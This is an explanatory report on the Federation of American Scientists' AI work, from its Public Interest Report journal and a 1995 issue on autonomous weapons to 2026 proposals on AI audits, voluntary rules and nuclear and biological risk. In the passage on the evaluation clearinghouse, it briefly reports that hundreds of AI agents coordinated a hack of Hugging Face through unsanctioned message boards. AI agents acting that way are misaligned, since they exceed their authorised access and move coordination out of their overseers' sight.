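# The Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report and the Federation's work on AI

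## What was the Public Interest Report, and did it cover AI?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit science and technology policy organisation in Washington. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded it in 1945, and nuclear weapons have been its main subject for most of its history. Its journal, the Public Interest Report, began as a newsletter for members, and the latest issue found is from December 2016. The journal contained very little about artificial intelligence (AI). One issue, from January/February 1995, mentions AI by name and discusses weapons that fire without a human decision. Most of the Federation's AI work has appeared elsewhere, in short policy papers, reports and public comments on its website.

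Charles Ferguson, the Federation's president from 2010 to 2017, described its beginnings in *Reinvention and Renewal* (2016). After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, about a thousand scientists at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Hanford, Chicago and other sites began to organise. Nearly all the founders were rank-and-file researchers in their twenties and thirties. Willie Higinbotham led a group of them to Washington, where they went from office to office in Congress explaining atomic energy. Newsweek called them the "reluctant lobby", because many of them felt that science did not belong in politics. They won civilian control of the new Atomic Energy Commission but failed to get international control of nuclear energy.

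### From newsletter to journal

By 1970 the Federation was small and short of money. The Public Interest Report was then called the F.A.S. Newsletter, and its October issue, *New Improved Federation Management* (1970), announced that Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who had turned to studying the arms race, had become the Federation's first full-time director in two decades. The Federation needed three or four thousand members to pay for a Washington office, about twice as many as it had. Members received the newsletter every month except July, August and September, and much of it covered lobbying. The October issue also describes at length that summer's Senate fight over anti-ballistic missiles. The physicist Barry Casper spent six weeks in Washington as a volunteer, and the Federation sent every senator's office a series of wall-sized charts of congressional testimony.

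Stone ran the Federation until 2000. In the anniversary issue of the *Public Interest Report* (May 2016), he recalled critics whispering that FAS was just "Jeremy and a telephone", since he worked from a one-room office and got well-known scientists to approve his petitions and testimony. He said he worked this way for thirty years. The Federation's obituary of Stone quotes a classified 1975 cable in which Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, called FAS "legitimate and prestigious" and Stone a highly regarded lobbyist.

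The journal got its new name in Stone's fourth year. The September 1973 issue, *Food* (1973), still has "F.A.S. Newsletter" at its head. The October issue, *The Responsibility of Scientists Under Conditions of Detente* (1973), has "F.A.S. Public Interest Report", with "Formerly the FAS Newsletter" underneath. The volume numbers continued without a break and rise by one a year to 2016. That puts volume 1 in 1948, although the Federation's archive of the journal starts in 1946.

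By May 1979 FAS had 7,000 members, and the Public Interest Report came out monthly except in July and August, at $25 a year. It was more a working bulletin for a lobby of scientists than an academic journal, and that month's issue, *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979), is a fair example. The magazine The Progressive wanted to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, and the government had gone to court to stop it. The Federation disliked both possible outcomes: publication might help other countries build the bomb, and a ban would be the first court order in American history to stop a magazine from publishing. It proposed mediation by two scientists and two people from the media, chaired by a jurist. The judge took up the idea and the government agreed, but the magazine declined, and the judge issued a temporary injunction. The Federation printed its two briefs to the court in full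 so that members could examine them, and in the same weeks it was polling members by post on the SALT arms treaty.

By 1995 membership had dropped to 3,000 and the journal had become bimonthly. Membership is the closest figure to a readership count, but it excludes people who only subscribed. A membership, which included the journal, still cost $25, as did a subscription alone; students and retired people could join for half price. In early 2006 the Federation of American Scientists charged $50 and described the contents as reports on its own activities and analysis from its programmes. The cover of the Spring 2011 *Public Interest Report* (2011) carries the subtitle "The magazine for science & security", and Ferguson called it an online magazine in a *President's Message* introducing another redesign.

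### The 1995 issue on military technology

Steven Aftergood, a member of the Federation's staff who for many years directed its project on government secrecy, wrote nearly all of *Monitoring Emerging Military Technologies* (1995), with a grant from the New-Land Foundation. The Pentagon was then much taken with the idea of a "revolution in military affairs", meaning that information technology would change war as deeply as tanks and aircraft had done between the world wars. Aftergood thought the underlying technical trends were real and the rhetoric suspect. He asked outright whether the revolution might be a scam, a new wrapping for old budgets. He also gave space to Desert Hammer VI, an exercise of April 1994 in which the Army first tried out its digital equipment on a large scale. The digitally equipped force lost to a conventional opponent that fooled its infrared sensors with false sources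 of heat. (In fairness, he noted, the resident opponent at that training ground beats almost everyone.)

AI comes in on the second page. Aftergood listed "artificial intelligence and robotics" with space technologies and nanotechnology as fields where political and strategic issues might arise, and then set out what he would ask of any such technology:

- Does it pose a unique threat to national or global security?
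- Does it offer a significant new capability?
- Could it allow a dramatic cut in military spending?
- Would its side effects violate humanitarian or other norms?
- Could its development disrupt the international order or threaten basic liberties?

The answers were meant to help decide, for each technology, whether to encourage or oppose further development. Aftergood did not apply the questions to AI. They are still useful, but they leave a large gap if used on AI today, because all five concern what a technology does in the world when it works, not whether the people who build a system can get it to do what they intend. He came closest to this issue in his conclusion, where he quoted a warning from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, that future weapons "cannot be trusted blindly or simply substituted for humans".

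The longest passage that bears on AI is about unmanned vehicles. The Central Intelligence Agency had just flown small surveillance drones over Bosnia. In *STAR 21*, a forecast for the Army, the Council expected swarms of aircraft the size of songbirds, and land war in which unmanned systems "operating mostly under computer control" might take the place of the tank. Aftergood wrote that unmanned ground vehicles would draw on advances in robotics and AI and could increasingly replace soldiers, either under remote control or by running on their own programming. He added that once fighting had sped up beyond human pace, there might in some cases no longer be a "man in the loop", a person with authority over the machine.

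He took the argument for this from the Council's forecasters. They had often heard that no national leader would tolerate a machine deciding whether to fire, and they called this wishful thinking. Leaders had already tolerated land and sea mines, which in effect make that decision, as well as chemical warfare and the nuclear bombing of cities. The forecasters believed that letting machines decide brings a military advantage, and that someone would therefore do it.

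This is hard to fault as a prediction about leaders, but the comparison with mines is weaker than it looks. A mine goes off when something touches or approaches it, in a place chosen by whoever laid it, whereas the machine would search an area and pick out its own targets. Tolerance of mines therefore does not settle whether governments would, or should, accept such a machine. The other precedents support both sides, since by 1995 treaties restricted chemical weapons and campaigners were pressing for a ban on anti-personnel mines. Aftergood himself pointed to proposals to prohibit landmines and blinding weapons, and expected other candidates for "preemptive arms control" as new technologies matured, but he did not name autonomous weapons as one of them.

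The worry predated the drones. The 1970 newsletter announcing Stone's appointment reported that Herbert York, the Federation's new chairman and a former chief engineer at the Pentagon, had been warning congressional committees of a trend towards automatic control of nuclear weapons.

### "As smart as chickens"

The same issue contains a numerical forecast of machine intelligence by Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had written a paper on defence research in July 1993. Canavan placed a military computer of the time, which performed more than 300 million computations a second, between a worm and a bee. He projected that information processing would improve by a factor of 2^20, or roughly a million, over about forty years. The resulting machines would be "about as smart as chickens" in absolute terms and "brilliant squared" by the standards of the day.

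The "million times" in the text comes from twenty doublings, a factor of 1,048,576, which over forty years means one doubling every two years. Aftergood also cited Martin Libicki of the National Defense University, who put the doubling time at between one and a half and three years. The forecast is very sensitive to this figure. Over forty years, the improvement would be about ten thousand times with a doubling every three years and about a hundred million times with one every year and a half.

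Canavan converted computer speed into intelligence by counting connections, like those between nerve cells. A millionfold improvement corresponded to a trillion connections, which implies that the computers of 1993 had about a million. The issue gives the human figure as 1,000 trillion, a thousand times as many as the chicken-level machine would have. Closing that gap would take ten more doublings, or twenty more years. On this reckoning, computers would reach the level of chickens in about 2033 and of people in about 2053.

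By late 2026, seven years before the 1995 forecast expected machines to match a chicken, AI systems could hold a conversation, write working computer programs and solve difficult problems in mathematics. These are only some kinds of ability, and a chicken has others. But nobody who took the forecast at its word in 1995 would have expected this from a machine with a thousandth of the capacity of a human brain.

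Canavan's forecast probably went wrong because of what it left out, rather than because of its doubling rate. He compared one computer with one brain, and his millionfold improvement would give a machine capable of some 300 trillion computations a second. Developers now train a large AI model on great numbers of processors running together. The forecast also considered only hardware, so it missed the progress in algorithms that has added a great deal to what models can do.

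Aftergood had added a remark in brackets that has held up better than the forecast. He wrote that computers were already "smarter" than people by some important criteria, including memory and some ways of acquiring and processing information.

### Twenty-one issues without AI

The 1995 issue promised periodic updates on emerging technologies. No update on AI has turned up in the journal, nor has any other article on AI or autonomous weapons. If such an article exists, it is most likely in the issues from the 1980s or from around 2000.

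For later years, the *Public Interest Reports Archive* on the Federation's website briefly summarizes 21 issues, from spring 2005 to summer 2012. Thirteen of the summaries mention nuclear weapons, power stations or radioactive material. The other subjects were mostly energy-saving buildings, the small arms trade, biological security and space. Eight summaries touch on computing, often only marginally, as with an article about bringing Twitter to North Korea. Two issues were devoted to it. The fall 2007 issue was about learning technologies, including virtual worlds and Immune Attack, an educational game the Federation was developing. The summer 2012 issue was about cyber security, with articles on international cooperation, US policy and espionage. An article on cyber warfare had also appeared in fall 2010. None of the 21 summaries mentions AI. They are only a sentence or two long, so they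 could have left out an article on AI, but it cannot have been the main subject of an issue.

The share of nuclear subjects grew under Ferguson, a physicist and former naval officer. Six of the twelve summaries from before his arrival name a nuclear subject, as do seven of the nine from after it. The title of a profile of him in Scientific American, *Leader of Venerable Scientific Watchdog Group Renews Focus on "Nuclear Dangers"*, suggests the shift was deliberate. Nearly all of the eight articles in the October 2015 issue of the *Public Interest Report* concern nuclear weapons or nuclear energy. The May 2016 issue marked the Federation's seventieth anniversary with recollections by the physicist Freeman Dyson, Stone and others, and the June 2016 issue covered arms control, missile defence and nuclear security.

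The December 2016 issue covered similar subjects. In a post titled *FAS Public Interest Report*, Kearney (2016) reposted the Federation's announcement of the issue, which lists articles on nuclear winter, the radiation released at Chernobyl and the number of people it killed. No later issue is known. Ferguson had written for all four of these last issues. In June 2017 he announced in *Special Message from FAS President Charles Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2017) that he was leaving for a post at the National Academy of Sciences. Whether his departure had anything to do with the journal is unknown.

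People at the Federation wrote about military AI on its website instead. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* summarises a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The panel thought that the brittleness of existing designs had held back the benefits of autonomy, and it called China's investment in unmanned systems "alarming". Another post covers a study of AI for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. JASON held that most so-called autonomous weapons merely follow rules, however complex, and that the Pentagon's use of the word "autonomous" could add to public confusion. These posts summarise other people's reports with some commentary, and don't call for any government action themselves.

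### What the Federation publishes now

In its current work on AI, the Federation typically publishes policy memos, short papers that each propose a specific action to a named part of government. Many come from the Day One Project, which FAS began in 2019 to help outside experts turn their ideas into proposals. The Federation also publishes a newsletter on Congress, comments to agencies that have asked for the public's views, and longer reports. Some of these reports came from an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute that ended in May 2026.

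A memo has to recommend a specific action, while a journal article can simply describe a problem. In 1995, Aftergood could describe the prospect of weapons with no human in the loop, say that institutions would find it hard to set standards, and end there. In a memo, Aftergood would also have had to name the office that should act and say what it should do, such as require a person to approve each strike or fund tests of how often the machine picks the wrong target. One current proposal, for an AI evaluation clearinghouse, is of this type. Readers can check later whether the government followed a memo's recommendation, but the form is harder to use for a writer who, like Aftergood in 1995, has a problem and no remedy.

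FAS also has rules for authors who use generative AI. The *FAS Statement on Generative AI Use*, last updated in March 2025, covers staff, fellows and memo authors, and FAS calls its principles provisional. Authors may use any tool, but they should first consider whether the project needs it, given the electricity and water that AI consumes. They must never enter sensitive FAS data or personal information. They must check the tool's output and are solely responsible for its errors, including invented facts. The rules don't limit how much of a memo a model may draft, but authors must tell their supervisor or editor that they used AI, and the published work must name the tool and the date or version. The sample wording credits Elicit, a research assistant, with help in January 2025, and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, with refining ideas in February 2025.

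## How does the Federation want AI systems to be tested and regulated?

In 2026 the Federation published proposals for testing the most capable AI models and for governing everyday uses of AI. The most detailed testing plan is for a national clearinghouse that would assign outside auditors to AI companies at random. Companies could choose whether to take part, and a separate essay explains how voluntary schemes might become law. The proposals for everyday uses are in SOURCE CODE, a set of ten memos written mostly by people outside the Federation.

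### The evaluation clearinghouse

Nicholas P. Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh set out the clearinghouse plan in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a policy memo the Federation of American Scientists published on 28 September 2026. Their byline lists no employer, so it is unclear whether either works for the Federation. An AI company that wants an outside check on its model now hires the auditor itself and can pick one whose methods make the model look good. The auditor also wants to be hired again. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. They add that AI auditors have no agreed standards to test against.

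They also write that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This is overstated, because the UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, also test frontier models. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves cite CAISI's evaluations as a reason to put it in charge of their scheme. It would be more accurate to say that government testers largely depend on companies for access, and that a company that commissions an audit chooses its own auditor.

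Even a respected outside group can end up depending on the company it is examining. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* singles out a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as the most emblematic incident of the year. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated the hack through unsanctioned message boards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies bill for the use of a model, and that OpenAI paid for them. That arrangement is awkward, though it is not evidence that METR went easy on OpenAI.

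Under the plan, Congress would pass a bill giving CAISI a basis in statute and creating the clearinghouse as a private non-profit. CAISI would set testing standards and approve the clearinghouse's rules. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors by tier and speciality, so a small firm that tests only for bias could qualify without expertise in biological weapons. The tiers would follow four levels of assurance that a group of researchers proposed in January 2026. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

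Suppose that a company is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, and hopes to sell it to federal agencies. The process would run as follows:

1. The company asks the clearinghouse for an audit at a particular level and pays a fee from a published schedule. The fee depends on things like its revenue, its research budget and the size of the model. A university laboratory might pay nothing.
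2. The clearinghouse lists the auditors accredited for that kind of work and strikes out any with a conflict of interest. Say six remain. It draws one at random, and the staff have no say in the choice. The chosen auditor then drops out of the draw until the others have had a turn.
3. The auditor tests the model against CAISI's standards, which would also cover how much access an auditor needs to the company's systems and information.
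4. Once the work is complete, the clearinghouse pays the auditor from the pool of fees. The amount depends on the work done, whatever fee the company paid.
5. The clearinghouse stores the results, publishes what it can, and shares fuller details with regulators who need them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh leave unclear how much the public would learn from the last step. They promise a public repository of audit results with the sensitive parts removed, but their table of the clearinghouse's functions lists only "aggregate anonymized results", which would not show a buyer how this model performed.

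A bad result would not stop the release either. The proposal deliberately leaves out any legal mandate or enforcement power. Instead, it suggests requiring an audit from companies that want to sell to the government, including through FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. The wording would require a company to have had an audit but doesn't mention passing it. There is also no rule against withdrawing after the draw and applying again, though one would be easy to add. Since the first auditor would by then be out of the draw, a company that disliked its auditor could be sure of getting a different one.

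The closest model for the clearinghouse is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It is a private non-profit that inspects the firms auditing public companies, and those companies fund it through a fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and budget. But public companies still choose their own auditors. For the lottery, Garcia and Siegel Singh cite a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, that required the SEC to study having a board assign rating agencies to issuers. The SEC did the study but declined to set up the board. The lottery is the most original part of the plan and would do the most for auditors' independence, but none of Garcia and Siegel Singh's examples shows it working.

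### Cost, access and capture

Garcia and Siegel Singh estimate the cost at about $180 million over three years, with $100 million of it in the first. That first $100 million includes roughly $40 million to run the clearinghouse, $12 million for CAISI's new work, and a one-off $50 million seed fund to cover waived fees and help new auditors get started. The clearinghouse would repay the seed fund from later fees. They also want CAISI to have about $85 million a year for its existing duties, which would bring the three-year total to about $435 million. They hope fees will eventually replace public money, but this depends on how many companies volunteer, and they warn Congress to expect to pay until then.

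Their proposal does less to address delay. Using CAISI would get the scheme running sooner than founding a new regulator, but they set no time limit for an audit, and an auditor chosen by lot may have to learn an unfamiliar company's systems from scratch. A company racing a competitor could skip the audit. CAISI could also become a bottleneck. In a separate memo on Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, the Federation of American Scientists advised against giving CAISI the testing work, partly because it might not have the staff to evaluate enough models within 30 days. Supervising auditors is a smaller job than testing models, but it needs the same scarce experts.

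Auditors also need access to information that companies keep secret. Accreditation standards would specify what access they need, and redaction would keep sensitive findings from being published. These measures do more to prevent leaks than to secure access, because a company that does not want to admit auditors can stay out of the scheme.

More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for much deeper access. They want every frontier company to have independent evaluators working inside it, who would examine training, safeguards and serious incidents as well as the models. They would exclude evaluators that AI companies own or do other significant business with, and ban any payment that depends on the findings. But they would let the companies choose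 their evaluators. This kind of access would be hard to combine with a lottery, because evaluators who spend months inside a company may form the comfortable relationship that the lottery is meant to prevent.

A shortage of auditors would weaken the lottery too. If only two firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a company knows it will get one of them. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, favoured federal support for independent auditors and wanted the government to build up its own testing as a backstop. Garcia and Siegel Singh rely on the seed fund, the tiers and steady pay to bring in new firms. Attracting newcomers can conflict with keeping standards high. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose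 AI*, a proposal for an independently managed fund, would require assessors to have a record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which a new firm may not have.

The lottery would stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, but it would not protect the clearinghouse itself, which would come to depend on the industry's fees. After Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026, speakers on a Lawfare podcast discussed whether America's allies would accept an industry-funded American body as an international standard-setter. The same question would apply to the clearinghouse.

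CAISI's power of approval should limit the industry's influence, but it exposes the clearinghouse to political pressure. The PCAOB, which Garcia and Siegel Singh use as their model, shows the risk. The law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes how the SEC removed four of the board's five members and cut its budget. Garcia and Siegel Singh concede that CAISI lacks the SEC's culture of independent oversight, and would like an independent digital regulator to take over the job one day. But they also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which would presumably affect a new regulator too.

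Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a much larger role for the government. Under its August 2026 blueprint, the government would set binding standards, penalise companies that break them and do the main testing itself. It would also accredit private verifiers and, in the final phase, assign one for each area of risk. This avoids the problem of companies declining to take part, but it requires a law that Congress has not passed and far more government testers.

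The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people and neglect the harms that affect people most. Garcia and Siegel Singh largely agree. They want audits to cover bias, privacy and manipulation as well as catastrophic risks. They also write that an audit does not guarantee safety and should not replace regulation. Even so, a company that passes an audit would probably advertise it as proof of safety.

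### From voluntary commitments to binding rules

A few weeks before the clearinghouse memo, the Federation published *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), which argues for making such schemes compulsory. It distinguishes hard law, which courts and regulators enforce, from soft law, meaning voluntary commitments, standards and guidance that they do not enforce. Soft law is quick to write, and companies tend to cooperate because they help to draft it, but they can stop following it. Hard law lasts, though a bill on AI may be out of date before it leaves committee. Liu, whose byline also gives no employer, proposes starting with soft law and planning from the outset how to make it binding.

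The main precedent is the Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST issued in 2014. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, so agencies were working with it before they had to. In 2017 an executive order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it. An agency that did badly risked its computing budget. The framework then spread to companies through government contracts. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, also gave companies that follow recognised security standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

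Liu's example of failure is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code that the Obama administration published in 2012 and meant to turn into law. The administration drafted a bill in 2015, but industry said it would block innovation, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the different outcomes for privacy and cybersecurity to the government's leverage. The government controls its agencies' budgets and its contractors' terms, but it "isn't Facebook's customer". It does buy AI, so Liu expects the approach used for cybersecurity to work again.

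This is plausible for the AI that agencies buy, but the precedent is weaker for the rest of the market. Liu acknowledges that the framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. The state laws reward companies for good security but don't punish those that ignore it. Federal purchasing would also have little influence on a company that sells mainly to the public. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford instead uses the example of aviation, where companies' own practices became industry standards and then law. That took decades, and AI is changing much faster than aircraft did.

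Others defend voluntary testing as it is. *Kicking the Tires*, from the Washington think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, responds to reports that the Trump administration might require AI companies to give the government first access to new models. The foundation doubted that the president had the legal authority to require this. Existing law does allow a trial period in which companies voluntarily share with CAISI models that have materially new abilities. The trial could start immediately, without waiting for Congress.

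A voluntary standard can also gain force without a statute. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, regulators and courts often use voluntary standards as reference points. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for industry, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The case for keeping testing voluntary is strongest while nobody knows which tests are worth requiring, since a statute could lock in a bad one. But the company that most needs testing can then refuse it.

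In practice that freedom may be limited. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the federal framework "voluntary" in name only. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to end public access to its Fable and Mythos models. It did so without explicit authority from Congress and, according to the think tank, in near-total secrecy. A company in that position might prefer a binding law, because it would at least know in advance what the government can demand.

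In its 2025 response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the Federation of American Scientists opposed letting Congress override state rules on AI while there are no national standards, because the states can work out what good practice looks like. California may soon test this idea. Its legislature passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers of AI by 2028, Stan reported.

### SOURCE CODE

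Many people encounter AI as software that helps to decide a benefit claim, a work schedule or a bail hearing. The Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE*, an agenda on trust and fairness from June 2026, covers these uses in a framing essay and ten memos. The Federation presents the essay as its own. For the memos, it invited proposals through *Policy Sprint*, an open call run with the Kapor Foundation, and worked with outside experts from universities and civil society. For example, J.B. Branch, who wrote the memo on schools, works for the advocacy group Public Citizen and later became one of the Federation's AI safety fellows.

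The proposals fall into four groups, and several memos belong to more than one:

- **Government use of AI:** terms that states and schools should set when they buy AI, and a trial programme of representatives for people whose cases an AI system helps to decide.
- **Public engagement:** ways to give rural communities a voice, and agreements that commit data centre developers to specific local benefits.
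- **Particular sectors:** safeguards for Medicaid, policing and schools, and for software that sets workers' pay and hours.
- **Redress:** ways to put harm right, such as using money from legal settlements with technology companies to pay for "digital resilience funds".

In the essay, the Federation argues that fairness has several definitions and that a system can meet one while failing another. COMPAS, a tool used in decisions on bail and sentencing, gave risk scores that were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. But the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS marked Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters in a given setting, because a technical test cannot determine that.

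The essay also describes laws that failed in practice. California required an inventory of the high-risk automated systems its agencies used. The first inventory listed none, although journalists and others had documented many. The state had relied largely on asking agencies by email. New York City required bias audits of hiring software, but many employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex, so auditors had little data to examine. The clearinghouse could have the same problem if companies do not keep the records its auditors need.

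Jon Peha's memo, *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026), is about software that drafts police reports. A police report is often the only written record of an arrest or a crash. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, insurers use it to assess liability, and officers rely on it when they testify months or years later. An invented detail in a draft could help charge an innocent person. The software is attractive because it could save time, as many officers spend hours a day on reports. Two vendors, Truleo and Axon, have claimed time savings of 80 to 90 per cent. Peha is cautious about these figures, which must depend partly on how carefully officers check the drafts.

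Each of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States has to decide about these tools for itself, usually without the expertise to do so. Peha wants the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, to set up a programme that evaluates AI-written reports and shares the findings. Each agency would then decide whether to adopt the technology, which product to buy, how to train its officers and what to tell the public. A small-town department would no longer have to rely on vendors' claims about how well their products work. But it could still ignore the findings, and the programme would have to keep testing as vendors update their software.

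In a memo that the Federation summarises in *Source Code* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch address a similar problem in state government. They criticise leaders who accept claims about AI's public benefits without checking them and go straight to planning how to use it. They want leaders to vet each system first and decide whether to use it at all.

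## How does the Federation think AI changes nuclear, biological and cyber risks?

The Federation's main claim is that AI has so far worsened existing dangers rather than created new kinds. For example, AI could leave leaders less time to judge a nuclear warning or make cyberattacks cheaper. The claim comes from the AI x Global Risk Nexus Project, which the Federation ran for 18 months with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from new technology. The Federation also considers whether an AI system could itself become the danger, but it mostly analyzes how people use AI.

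### The project and its central claim

The Future of Life Institute paid for the meetings and reports. At the first workshop, in February 2025, thirty people from government, universities, think tanks and funders discussed nuclear command systems. Later meetings covered biology, cybersecurity, military AI and artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that matches people at mental work. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* page lists six workshop memos, dated June 2025 to March 2026. More than 300 people attended the workshops. The project ended in May 2026 with a gala and a final report, the Federation's *Converging Risks* (2026). The memos mostly record what experts at the workshops thought, so they are better evidence of informed opinion than of how large the risks are.

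Angela Kellett, who works on the Federation's communications, stated the claim most directly in its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), writing that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. The final report is more guarded, saying that AI is not "currently" creating entirely new categories of harm but that more capable systems might.

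To organise the analysis, the Federation of American Scientists used a formula common in national security work:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the resulting damage. Because the terms multiply, moderate increases in each can greatly increase the risk. If AI raised each of them by half, the risk would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as large. Reducing just one term also lowers the risk. Vaccination, for example, greatly lowered the risk from polio although the virus still exists. The Federation calls the formula a rule of thumb because the terms affect one another, as when attackers adapt to a new defence. It does not put numbers on any of the dangers it discusses.

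### Less time to judge a nuclear alarm

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. The United States already uses older forms of AI in it, for instance to combine early-warning data from several command centres. Some experts hope that newer AI would give leaders more time to decide, but participants in the first workshop worried that it could give them less, according to the Federation's account, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

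Suppose that sensors report incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. Analysts need four minutes to compare the satellite and radar data, which leaves six for the decision. A new AI system does the comparison in one minute, which leaves nine. The president has gained three minutes, but the Federation's reports describe several ways to lose them again:

1. The system reports a probable attack with high confidence. People tend to trust a machine's answer too much, especially under pressure, a habit known as automation bias.
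2. Officers who used to compare the data themselves have lost practice. They also cannot see how the system reached its answer, so they have little basis for challenging it.
3. Because the answer came quickly, everyone expects a quick decision. Waiting starts to look like weakness, or like giving up the chance to act first.
4. The president puts nuclear forces on higher alert as a precaution. The other country's warning system detects this, and its leaders, who may wrongly believe that American launches are automatic, raise their own alert.
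5. Their reaction seems to confirm the original alarm. When someone finally traces the alarm to a faulty sensor, both sides are on alert and neither wants to back down first.

The president may therefore act in the third minute, with most of the extra time unused.

The closest real case in the final report is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, ignored it. His decision shows how valuable a person's doubt can be. But this is only one case, it didn't involve modern AI, and a better warning system might not have raised the alarm at all. The Federation concedes that AI has supported decisions in few nuclear crises, if any. Each step in the example is plausible, but nobody knows whether AI would cause more false alarms than it prevented.

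The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a second nuclear meeting, which over 60 people attended in February 2026. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because human diplomacy is slow and restrained. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, by contrast, treats AI adoption as a race. Participants thought AI posed less risk in weapons research and extreme risk in decision support. The risk in early warning is harder to rate. The 2025 workshop considered using older AI to merge data low-stakes, while the 2026 group thought that AI in this role might make accidental errors more likely.

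The 2026 memo also describes the danger that AI might help a country find its rival's hidden nuclear weapons. The rival could then no longer be sure of retaliating after an attack, and might feel pressure to fire first.

Outside writers largely share these concerns. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) also warns that faster decisions leave less room for human judgement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers it unlikely that any government will let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes such promises but warns that AI elsewhere in the command system could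 still give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

The Federation of American Scientists recommended keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It also said that before adding AI elsewhere, the government should check whether a simpler change would bring the same benefit at less risk. The second recommendation is more useful, because countries can gain time to decide without using AI. For example, a country that gave up plans to launch on warning would not have to decide before incoming missiles landed. A separate Federation memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a common method for judging such uses of AI.

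### Biology and the case for a single agency

In biology, the Federation worries most that AI reduces the knowledge an attacker needs. But it also notes that laboratory work, practical skill and access to materials remain serious obstacles, so how much AI adds to the danger depends on whether people were held back by a lack of knowledge. A high score on virology questions does not prove that a model could help someone do harm, so the Federation wants tests that focus on the obstacles that actually limit attackers. It also fears that an attack could unfold faster than health authorities can detect it and work out whether the outbreak is natural.

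It mainly recommends putting defences in place, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving disease surveillance, before widely available AI lowers the barriers much further. Many of these defences would also help against natural epidemics, so they would be worth having even if AI added little to the threat.

*Transforming American Biosecurity*, a June 2026 Federation paper by Sam Weiss Evans, asks for a larger change. No federal body's main job is to prevent biological threats to the country. Evans describes a "whoops then fix" cycle in which something goes wrong and the government hands the new task to whichever agency is most convenient. Dozens of agencies now share the work, and each tends to notice only the problems that its existing tools can handle.

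Evans offers a framework for a single agency, with seven design requirements. A first step would be section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill that would make the White House look for gaps in the present system and plan how to consolidate it. Evans gives the example of synthetic DNA screening, where basic oversight has taken two decades, and says a single agency would have had screening running in 18 months. That figure is a guess, since the agency never existed, and setting one up would also take time.

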